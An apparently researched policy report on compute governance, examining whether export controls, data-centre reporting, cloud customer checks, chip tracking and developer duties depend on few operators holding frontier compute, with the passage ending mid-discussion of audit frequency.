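# How far compute governance depends on a few operators holding frontier compute

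## What compute governance is and why the number of operators matters

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power and the machines that supply it. The policies vary widely and include bans on selling certain chips abroad, requirements that data centre owners report large clusters, and requirements that cloud companies check who their customers are. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the field broadly enough to include graphics processing units (GPUs, Nvidia's main product), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, chips designed for one kind of calculation). On that definition, the policies share only a focus on hardware over software.

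Governments turned to hardware partly because the other inputs to AI are so hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a dataset or an algorithm can copy it at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and two people can't both use the same hour of its time.

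Many of these policies are also practical because only a few companies run the largest AI computers. Whether the policies would still work after a change of hardware depends a good deal on whether the number of companies would stay small.

### How a model uses compute

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding a neural network huge amounts of data, often text from the internet, and adjusting the network's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. Engineers measure this work in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The arithmetic is done by accelerators, which are chips built or adapted for AI calculations. Training needs thousands of them working in parallel because one alone would take centuries.

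Figures from Sastry and colleagues show the scale of frontier training. By their estimate, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator of that period, has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, of which a training run might use 30%, and it rented for about $5.60 an hour. At those rates, a GPT-4-sized run takes about 19 million chip-hours and costs around $105 million. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would finish it in about 39 days and draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling.

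Once a developer has trained a model, answering each user's request is a separate calculation, called inference. A single copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes a great many copies. Amazon's cloud business estimated several years ago that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. But *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that compute governance has so far targeted training, because for a time that was where developers created new capability. "Frontier compute" therefore means the largest pools of AI computing power, of the size that developers use both to train and to serve the most capable models of the day.

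### From chip designer to user

Chip vendors such as Nvidia design and sell accelerators but usually don't manufacture them. TSMC in Taiwan does, and in 2020 it held roughly 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML knows how to build. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) still describes the chain as essentially Nvidia in design and TSMC in fabrication.

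GPU market share gives an incomplete picture of who designs AI chips because it leaves out every accelerator that isn't a GPU. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly on TPUs it designed itself.

The finished chips go to operators, the companies and public bodies that run large AI data centres for themselves or for customers. The biggest operators are the hyperscalers. The US hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together owned about 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, are smaller, newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators.

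Developers are the next link, and they are often separate companies from the operators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams use their parent companies' machines. The last link is the user, who types a question into an app and never deals with the operator.

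The supply chain is concentrated in at least two places. An analysis in Lawfare finds the most concentration in chip design, chipmaking equipment and fabrication, and significant concentration among compute providers as well. Much writing on the subject conflates concentration in chip production with concentration in compute provision, though either could change without the other. An export ban on chips relies on there being few vendors, while a reporting duty on data centres relies on there being few operators.

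The few large operators also use their data centres for work other than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest goes to ranking advertisements, recommending videos or serving other cloud customers. A regulator with a complete list of large data centres would know where frontier training could happen, but would still have to ask the operators which data centres are used for it.

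### Four properties and three conditions

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on four properties of compute.

- It is detectable. A frontier cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and needs its own power allocation. One estimate they cite found only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in the whole world in 2023. An owner could hide one underground, and a satellite photograph of a building shows nothing of the programs inside it.
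- It is excludable, meaning that somebody can withhold it. Whoever has the chip can cut a user off at the network, or at the plug.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and each model of chip has a known speed. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way.
- Its supply chain is concentrated, for the reasons above.

Their comparison rates compute "high" on all four properties and rates no other input "high" on any of them. They also say that the fourth property strengthens the other three, which seems right because counting chips is much easier when one company sold most of them.

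Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, divides things up differently. He gives only detectability, excludability and quantifiability as properties of compute, and treats the concentration of chip manufacturing as a window that is now narrowing. This is the more useful division for anyone worried about change. A chip will go on being a physical object that someone can count and unplug. The number of companies in a market is a fact about a particular decade. (It has a cost, too. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that excludability and concentration, the very features that give states and companies a lever, also make it hard to build pools of compute for public use.)

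The four properties explain why compute governance is possible. For how well it works, Sastry and colleagues give three conditions. Other things being equal, compute governance is more effective when:

1. it takes a large amount of compute to reach a given level of capability;
2. each unit of compute is expensive;
3. using a large amount of compute requires a large data centre.

The first two conditions together set the price of entry. A run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order would have required a developer to notify the government, costs about $520 million at the H100 prices above. That cost halves if either the number of operations needed for a given capability or the price per operation halves. The third condition determines what the money has to be spent on. The same run would occupy 20,000 H100s for more than six months, so a developer who wants to finish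 sooner needs a bigger cluster, and big data centres are rarer, more expensive to build and easier to spot than small ones.

The paper concedes that all three conditions are weakening. Better algorithms reach a fixed level of performance with fewer operations each year, better chips cut the price of an operation, and methods that need less communication between chips could let developers split a run across several smaller sites. But the paper argues that this matters most for a fixed capability. Matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper, while building the current best model keeps getting more expensive, provided that more compute continues to improve performance. On that view, compute governance gradually becomes less effective for older capabilities but remains effective at the frontier. Whether that is enough depends on which dangers concern the regulator, since it does little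 about any already present in last year's models.

The number of firms is a result of the three conditions, not part of them. The conditions do not specify a kind of chip either, but the chip affects the price of an operation and the need for a large site.

### What a lever is

In compute governance, a lever is a rule or power that lets a government see, limit or stop AI activity. Some levers act on the chips themselves, and the best known of these are the US restrictions on exports to China. The others act further down the supply chain.

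A **facility-level** lever acts on the data centre. US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) required companies to report any computing cluster in a single data centre with capacity above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed.

A **cloud-level** lever applies to services that rent out computing time. The same order required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks must. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposing that cloud companies act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers.

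A **model-level** lever acts on a developer based on the models it has trained. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

Only the last example is still in force. The White House revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Ansari sees the order as a precedent because it showed that a government can administer such reporting, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a firm wanted to cheat. He also notes that both the US and EU rules relied on companies' self-reported figures, with no independent technical check.

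All three levers rest on the assumption that few organisations will ever be subject to them. Heim and colleagues see an advantage in working through compute providers because the rules then affect a small set of key customers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly argues that, because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a model-level threshold can cover the most powerful systems without affecting universities and small companies.

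However, the levers don't all apply to the same firms. Meta owns one of the world's largest stocks of accelerators but has no cloud division, so a rule about cloud customers, read literally, would not cover it. Heim and colleagues address this by counting a company that supplies compute to its own AI teams as a provider.

### The thesis and its rival

This report tests the thesis that these levers work because few organisations run frontier compute, so whether the levers last depends more on market structure than on the type of chip. If the thesis holds, someone assessing a new kind of hardware should spend less time on the physics and more on who will own the machines.

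Google's TPUs are already some evidence for this. They are a different chip from a different designer, and they have ended up in the data centres of a company that was among the largest operators anyway. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a parallel argument about software. It says that new training methods may let more actors do advanced work, but predicts that the hyperscalers will stay ahead because a large operator can quickly adopt any method that helps a small one. It adds that very fast memory accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, which most would-be rivals can't afford. This forecast is plausible, but it doesn't show that the gap between the leading operators and everyone else will stay wide.

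The rival view is that a change in the kind of hardware used for computing could remove the conditions that compute governance depends on. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue something close to this about neuromorphic, or brain-inspired, chips. In the designs they have in mind, a circuit does work only when a signal arrives, and the natural unit of computation is the spike, a brief pulse, so there are no floating-point operations for a legal threshold to count. They warn that export controls with compute thresholds may miss such chips entirely. Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, which produced about 73 times as much text per unit of energy as an H100 in a test on a small language model with 3 billion weights.

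That number calls for caution because the H100 was handling one request at a time, while the NorthPole system was handling 28. Operators normally have a GPU serve many requests together, which spreads its power use over far more output. The test also did not include training.

There are two claims here, and they threaten different things. The first is that operation counts will stop working as a measure. That is a real problem for the EU's threshold, but a legislature could write the rule in another unit, such as energy per inference, which Kashif and colleagues suggest, and it would still apply to the same firms. The second is that hardware could become so cheap and efficient that nobody needs a large data centre. That would remove both the second and third conditions, and rewriting the threshold wouldn't restore them. Kashif and colleagues give good evidence for the first claim but rather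 little for the second. They say neuromorphic chips are still made in small production runs, with high upfront design costs.

Sastry and colleagues dismissed the worry about new kinds of hardware in a footnote. They considered quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training, and optical computing mostly speculative. They thought neuromorphic chips were useful mainly for inference and would probably still need the existing silicon supply chain in the short term. The point about inference is less reassuring than it was in early 2024, because regulators now want visibility into inference too. *Beyond Training* finds that commercial platforms' existing tools for overseeing inference cover less of it as more runs on local machines. A very efficient chip would let more inference run locally.

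The disagreement comes down to what happens after a much better chip arrives. Thousands of new owners might each buy a few, or the present operators might buy them by the million and train something larger. To judge which is likelier, and what it would do to a particular lever, an assessor has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Does the lever act on the company that sells the chip or on the organisation that runs it?
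2. Why does the lever need those organisations to be few, and what would fail first if there were five hundred of them?
3. How many are there now, and what share do the largest hold?
4. Which causes of that concentration lie in the chip, and which lie in things like capital and electricity?
5. What happened to ownership when another industry changed its chips? Bitcoin mining, which went from GPUs to ASICs, is the obvious case.
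6. Who would buy and run the new hardware?
7. Could the new hardware, or a new way of training, let many small owners do what now takes one large operator?
8. Could competition law or national computing programmes add operators even if the hardware stayed the same?
9. Given all that, would the lever still work as written, work after a redraft, or stop working?

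## Which levers act on chip vendors and which on operators

Assessing a lever starts with working out which firm has to act, what it knows, and what it can refuse to do. Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s and rents 4,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Nvidia knows who ordered the chips and where it shipped them, and it can refuse the sale. The neocloud knows who is renting the chips and for how many hours, and it can close the account, but only the developer knows what model it is training.

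Until November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), US rules required a licence to ship advanced GPUs to about 40 countries and, anywhere in the world, to a company with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that companies in China couldn't lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. It also reports that demand fell in China, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of AI chips. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on rented Nvidia chips even if Nvidia followed every rule about sales.

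### Levers on chip vendors and their suppliers

An export control acts on whoever ships the chip. The shipper applies for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, grants or refuses it. Whether a chip is covered depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of a little under 16,000 when working on 16-bit numbers. The formula is the same for every vendor, so a start-up that sells a chip with the same TPP needs the same licence.

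A vendor has good information about who has its chips and where on the day of the sale, but this information gets worse afterwards because buyers can resell or move them. According to Ansari, export controls assume that someone will check the end user after the sale, spot chips that travel through third countries, and stop a buyer from combining many weaker chips into one strong cluster, but the controls don't provide for any of this.

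Controls on manufacturing equipment act earlier in the supply chain. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of chipmaking machines, including ASML's most advanced lithography systems. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, would tighten these restrictions. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported in early December 2026 that the bill gives US officials a period to negotiate with allies and then directs them to impose the controls extraterritorially. Toolmakers would also need US permission to service restricted machines that Chinese factories already own. Equipment controls work slowly because they don't affect existing chips, but they apply no matter who designs the next chip, since every Chinese designer needs a factory.

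US regulators have also tried to regulate new chip designers through the factories that make their chips. Under rules that BIS tightened in November 2026, foundries and the firms that package and test chips must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS removed two of the ways to overcome this presumption for designers in certain countries. BIS also now requires a licence to ship an advanced data-centre chip to any destination if its designer is neither "approved" nor "authorised". These rules affect newcomers immediately. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers with headquarters in Israel, among other countries, can't qualify as authorised and face disruption unless they already have approved status.

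Switching chip vendors may not avoid the licence requirement, because anyone who designs a rival to the H100 probably still has to have it made by TSMC or Samsung, where the requirement also applies. The foundry rule would miss devices that need no advanced logic process, which is possible for some optical or brain-inspired hardware, and chips from a factory that can ignore US law.

A chip registry would record who owns each accelerator after every transfer, making up for the vendor's declining knowledge of who holds it. Ansari finds registries in proposals for an international "pause button" on AI computing. BIS now has a much more modest requirement that exporters using the exemption for US-headquartered customers in five countries file monthly reports. These must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports give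 BIS a record of each sale but don't track where the chip is afterwards.

#### Location checks and other functions built into chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make chips easier to track after they are sold. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose among several kinds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip, and describes location signals as the toughest option.

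One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This method can confirm that a chip is somewhere near Singapore, but not which building it is in. A slow reply proves little, because congestion also causes delay.

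In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's people had said in technical discussions that of course they could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the US would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The announcement mostly settles whether tracking is feasible for honest operators, but it doesn't show how well the checks would work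 against a smuggler who tampers with the server.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about as many chips as in one cluster of the size companies had to report under Executive Order 14110. Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for refusing. The requirement is only Nvidia's condition of doing business, so a neocloud that replaced its Nvidia GPUs with another vendor's chips would no longer have a reason to run the software.

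A statute would be stronger than Nvidia's policy because it could apply to every covered chip, but its weak point may be the choice of mechanism. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, fairly objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee text allows "periodic" audits. An operator who can predict an inspection can move the incriminating hardware first.

Engineers have also proposed chips that count their own operations and stop at a licensed limit. Ansari describes one design with 10,000 security blocks on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, which together would take up less than 1% of an H100. A second design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. The cheapest approach would adapt counters already in the H100, but these were built for debugging and firmware can access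 them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Each new vendor would also have to build it in, so a rapid change of hardware could undo a decade's work on metering unless the law requires metering on every accelerator sold.

### What operators know and what they can refuse

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending the duty to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order had also required cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model, and the Commerce Department had proposed a rule on customer identification in early 2024.

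The duty to report clusters applied regardless of who made the chips, so an owner who replaced Nvidia GPUs with Google TPUs would still have had to report, as long as someone could count the operations. But the threshold was so high that a company with 20,000 H100s, enough to train a GPT-4-sized model, did not have to report them.

#### The four roles of a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose a fuller set of jobs for operators, whom they call compute providers: securing, record keeping, verifying and enforcing.

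Securing means protecting the models and data in the data center. Providers already restrict physical access, update the firmware and keep customers' workloads apart. Heim and colleagues think these measures are enough to stop opportunists if customers do their share, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. They suggest that regulators set higher standards for any provider able to host frontier training.

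Record keeping means storing information about who used how much computing power. Providers already do most of this to bill customers and catch fraud, and the paper rates it "highly feasible". Providers need not send the records to the government routinely, but a regulator could ask for them after an accident or when it suspects that a developer has hidden a training run.

Verifying takes more work because the provider checks who the customer is and compares the customer's account of a job with what the machines did. For example, a developer might declare that it trained several models, each too small to report, and the provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that account.

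Providers enforce rules by refusing service. They can close an account, cut the number of chips or hold back a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. These measures apply to the customer's account. Providers can't currently identify and block one forbidden model, because they would have to look inside the customer's code.

Record-keeping is easiest to separate from development when the compute provider and the developer are different companies, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. When Google trains a model in its own data centres, it keeps the records that a regulator would use to check it. Counting Google as its own provider, as Heim and colleagues propose, closes the legal gap, but the regulator still relies on Google to report on itself.

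#### What a bill can and can't show

A provider's billing system records what type of chip a customer rented, how many and for how long. From these records the provider can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. For example, a customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days uses 14.4 million chip-hours. At peak speed those chips would perform about 5 × 10^25 operations, or about 1.5 × 10^25 at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume.

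The provider can tell from those two numbers that the customer can't have trained a model with 10^26 operations on this cluster, but may well have trained one above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate "compute accounting", and note that a customer's total use is an upper limit on any single job even when nobody knows what the jobs were. They also think customers would find billing data very hard or impossible to falsify.

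The bill looks the same whether the customer ran one large training job, twenty small ones, or a chatbot. To tell these apart, the provider needs technical data, such as power draw, traffic between machines, and how busy each chip was. According to Heim and colleagues, frontier training used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic inside the cluster and little contact with the internet. Serving a chatbot requires constant contact with outside users. In six interviews, commercial providers said they often already collect this sort of technical data to improve their services.

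Software can classify computing jobs with some success. Researchers trained classifiers on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing centre and reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Heim and colleagues reasonably caution against relying on that figure, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, and even a 5% error rate could mean 50 wrong labels in every 1,000 jobs. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a developer spreads training over several providers.

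A provider can't normally see a customer's code or training data, or which model the customer has deployed, and can't confirm that the customer ran a safety test. Providers design their services this way because customers want confidentiality. "Confidential computing", in which protected hardware certifies a fact about a job without revealing the rest, might eventually let customers prove what they ran.

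Most of the levers on operators still work after a change of chip, with some recalibration. The billing system needs a new figure for operations per hour. The classifiers need new examples, because Heim and colleagues expect providers to collect labelled data for each hardware configuration they offer. This might take a few months, but it is far easier than getting a new vendor to redesign its silicon. Compute accounting would be harder to adapt if the new machines didn't work in countable operations at all.

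Compute is harder to govern when more operators hold it. Each provider sees only its own customers, so a developer can rent a little from each without being noticed. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold. This works within one company, but to catch a customer who uses thirty providers, all thirty would have to pool their records, which they might not be allowed to do across borders. Machines that a developer owns and runs itself would not appear in any provider's billing records.

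### The November 2026 rule acts on both

The US position changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule still relies on export licences, but makes the need for one depend on whom the data centre serves. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

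In outline, Nvidia would need a licence to supply the Malaysian neocloud in any case, because the rule also covers shipments to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent. Nvidia would also have to obtain records of how the neocloud checks its customers and who owns them. If the neocloud won't hand over enough information, Nvidia is legally presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The 4,000 H100s rented to the Chinese developer come to about 63 million TPP, more than five times the limit.

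If the neocloud instead had no Chinese customers when it bought the chips but signed one a year later, the neocloud itself has to apply for a licence, even though Nvidia has already completed the sale. Operators that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts computing that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, if the paperwork is filed.

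This is another form of customer identification, which foreign cloud companies carry out because they want American chips. The rule's leverage over these companies comes from the chip vendor, while the information about customers comes from the companies themselves as operators.

It also covers much smaller amounts of computing power than the old cluster duty did. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, less than a hundredth of the cluster size in the executive order. A GPT-4-sized training run would take nearly three years on 750 H100s. A customer below the limit can adapt and run models but would struggle to train a large one from scratch, at least until better algorithms reduce the computing power needed.

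The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies and joined them for one training run might therefore still exceed the limit. Inference needs no such connection between sites, so ten separate contracts for it could probably stay under the limit, and the operators might not know about one another. Having more operators gives developers more room to split their rentals this way.

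The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also pressed for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now says such rentals to Chinese firms have been unlawful since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

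Congress may settle part of this. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. The act was still a bill in early December 2026, and the annual defence bill looked like the quicker route. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Match Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and it also has provisions on remote access. Congress had not yet passed that year's defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

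### Duties on developers

Model-level levers act on the developer rather than on hardware firms. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else does, including the training data and how the model behaved in testing, and can refuse to train or release it.

The EU AI Act is the main example in force. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and its timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The threshold of 10^25 operations stays fixed until the Commission changes it, but by Ansari's figures, frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the compute used to train the leading models grows from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act permits updates but contains no formula for them.

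Some American states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. An assessor of any such law, including Illinois' SB 315, should look first at how it defines a covered developer. A revenue test would still work if new hardware made operations hard to count, but it would miss a small company with an unusually capable model.

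There are fewer levers at the federal level. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026. They promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, but all of these commitments are voluntary.

Legally, these developer duties apply regardless of who made the chips or who owns them. A developer that trains on optical hardware spread over forty data centres owes the same report as one that uses a single building full of GPUs. But to enforce the duties, the regulator needs some way to find a developer that fails to report, and the obvious way is to ask the operator.

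### Are operator levers sturdier?

If levers depend more on market structure than on the chip, levers on operators should outlast levers on vendors. They mostly do when the vendor changes. A cluster report or a customer check works about as well on TPUs as on GPUs, while a tool like Fleet Intelligence covers only Nvidia's products. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, where there may be no sale for a vendor lever to act on.

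When ownership is spread across many companies, rules on vendors work better than rules on operators. If a thousand companies each owned 1,000 H100s, they would together own a million chips, but none would come near the 100,000 that would have triggered a report under the executive order. The vendor would still have an invoice for every company. A rule that applies at the point of sale can cover a buyer of eight chips as easily as a buyer of 80,000, and one vendor can hold records on thousands of customers whom a regulator would never find by looking for large data centers.

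A regulator could lower the reporting threshold enough to cover the thousand companies. It would then have to supervise a thousand operators, most of them without a compliance department, and the vendor's list would probably be the only good way to find them all.

Vendor levers also have a gap, because they don't cover what happens after the sale. The Chinese rentals are strong evidence of this, since the use continued despite strict vendor controls. American regulators responded by adding duties for operators while keeping the vendor controls.

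So the claim is about half right, because operator levers work only while ownership stays concentrated. If a new chip arrives and the present hyperscalers buy most of it, operator levers are the more reliable ones. If the chip is cheap and sells to thousands of small buyers, levers on the firms that design or manufacture it are more promising, provided those firms are still few. If a new kind of hardware has many makers and many owners, both kinds of lever would fail.

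The table shows how this applies to each lever. The counts are rough, and the shares are those given earlier, from Sastry and colleagues and from Epoch AI.

| Lever | Firm acted on | Number of such firms | Status in December 2026 | What makes it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | Chip vendors and other exporters | Few vendors; Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre GPUs | In force in the US | Vendor change, if the new chip escapes US law or the TPP measure |
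| Controls on chipmaking machines | Equipment makers | One for the most advanced lithography | In force; Match Act pending | Neither, unless new hardware doesn't need the machines |
| Licences for chips from unapproved designers | Foundries and packagers | Two leading foundries, TSMC and Samsung; more packagers | In force in the US | Neither, unless new hardware avoids advanced foundries |
| Location checks by Nvidia | Nvidia, through non-US neoclouds | One vendor | Company policy | Vendor change |
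| Location or inventory checks by law | Chip vendors and exporters | Few vendors | Chip Security Act pending | Vendor change, if the new chip falls outside the definition; many owners make inspections harder |
| Chip registry | Vendors, then each owner | Few vendors, many owners | Proposal | Both, if new vendors don't register chips and small owners don't report resales |
| On-chip metering | Chip vendors | Few | Needs research | Vendor change |
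| Reporting of large clusters | Operators | Five US hyperscalers own about 71% of AI compute | Executive Order 14110 revoked | Operators multiply and fall below the threshold |
| Customer identification and the four provider roles | Cloud providers, and operators that supply themselves | A few large ones and many smaller ones | US order revoked; the four roles are a proposal | Operators multiply |
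| Remote-access rule | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Few vendors, many data centres | In force since 19 November 2026; legal authority in doubt | Both |
| Duties set by training compute or revenue | Developers | A handful at the frontier | EU AI Act and SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Neither directly; operators multiplying makes hidden training harder to find |

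## Why a few large operators are easier to regulate than many small ones

Rules on operators work best while a few firms own most frontier compute. A regulator has to monitor operators, agree rules with them, and make unwilling ones comply. Having few operators makes monitoring much easier and usually makes negotiation easier too. The effect on enforcement is mixed, because large firms are easier to find but harder to punish.

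### The cost of supervising one more firm

Regulating a firm costs money before anyone inspects a machine, because the regulator's staff have to find out who owns the company, which sites it runs, how its billing system works and which of its engineers can answer questions. They have to do much of this work even for a small operator, whereas the cost of checking hardware grows with the number of chips.

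If F is the fixed cost per firm, N is the number of firms, and V is the cost of checking all the hardware in the industry, auditing every firm once costs N × F + V. If F were $1 million and V were $20 million, auditing five operators would cost $25 million and auditing 500 would cost $520 million, for the same number of chips. If F were close to zero, the number of operators would hardly affect the budget.

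Climate economists have used this reasoning to decide where to collect a carbon tax. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, propose that the United States collect most of the tax "upstream", near the mine, the well or the refinery, rather than where people burn the fuel. The country had 146 working refineries and about 247 million registered motor vehicles, so taxing oil at the refinery is far cheaper than monitoring exhaust pipes. It also had 1,438 coal mines and almost 450,000 gas wells, but the 500 largest gas operators produced over 93% of the gas. By their count, fewer than 3,000 collection points would cover 80% of US emissions, and the tax could reach almost 90% at a modest extra cost.

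They give two reasons why this works. A unit of fuel releases the same amount of carbon wherever it burns, so the government can tax the fuel without measuring the emissions. Who bears the cost of a tax also doesn't depend on who pays it to the government, so the government can collect it wherever collection is cheapest. They add that upstream collection costs less per unit of tax because of economies of scale in tax administration, which is roughly the point about F. This is plausible, but they had no data on administrative costs and say they relied on judgement.

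Only part of the argument carries over to compute. A regulator can count accelerators much as an energy department counts barrels of oil, and there are far fewer operators than users of AI. But the harm from an hour of computing depends on what the chip is doing. Metcalf and Weisbach find that the main problem with collecting a tax upstream is fuel that nobody burns, such as oil that ends up in asphalt, because the government has to refund the tax on it. The equivalent for AI is compute used by anyone other than the leading developers, which is probably more than half of the world's AI compute if Epoch AI is right about those developers' share.

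Gaps in coverage also matter more in regulating compute than in taxing carbon. A carbon tax that misses 7% of gas production still achieves about 93% of its intended effect on gas, but a regulator who oversees 93% of AI compute might miss the one training run it most needed to find. The regulator needs to know how many operators could host such a run and whether it oversees all of them.

The stage nearest the source doesn't always have the fewest firms. The United States had 1,470 coal-fired generating units and almost the same number of coal mines. When Metcalf and Weisbach wrote, no existing carbon price applied upstream. The European scheme applied to power plants and large industrial sites, which they suggest may have been a way to leave out transport, where fuel taxes were already high.

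Supervision is cheaper when there are few operators, but banking suggests that a determined government can supervise many. US law requires a full on-site examination of every insured bank, generally once every 12 to 18 months, and there are roughly 4,000 of them. Supervisors manage this because they have thousands of examiners and fund much of the work with fees on the banks. A legislature could fund the supervision of 500 data-centre operators in the same way. The savings from having few operators matter most to a new agency with a small staff.

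### What ten audits a year can deter

Suppose a regulator can carry out ten full audits a year and catches an operator breaking the rules only if it audits that operator in the same year. With five operators, it can audit each one twice a year. With 500 operators of equal size, it can audit each one only once every 50 years.

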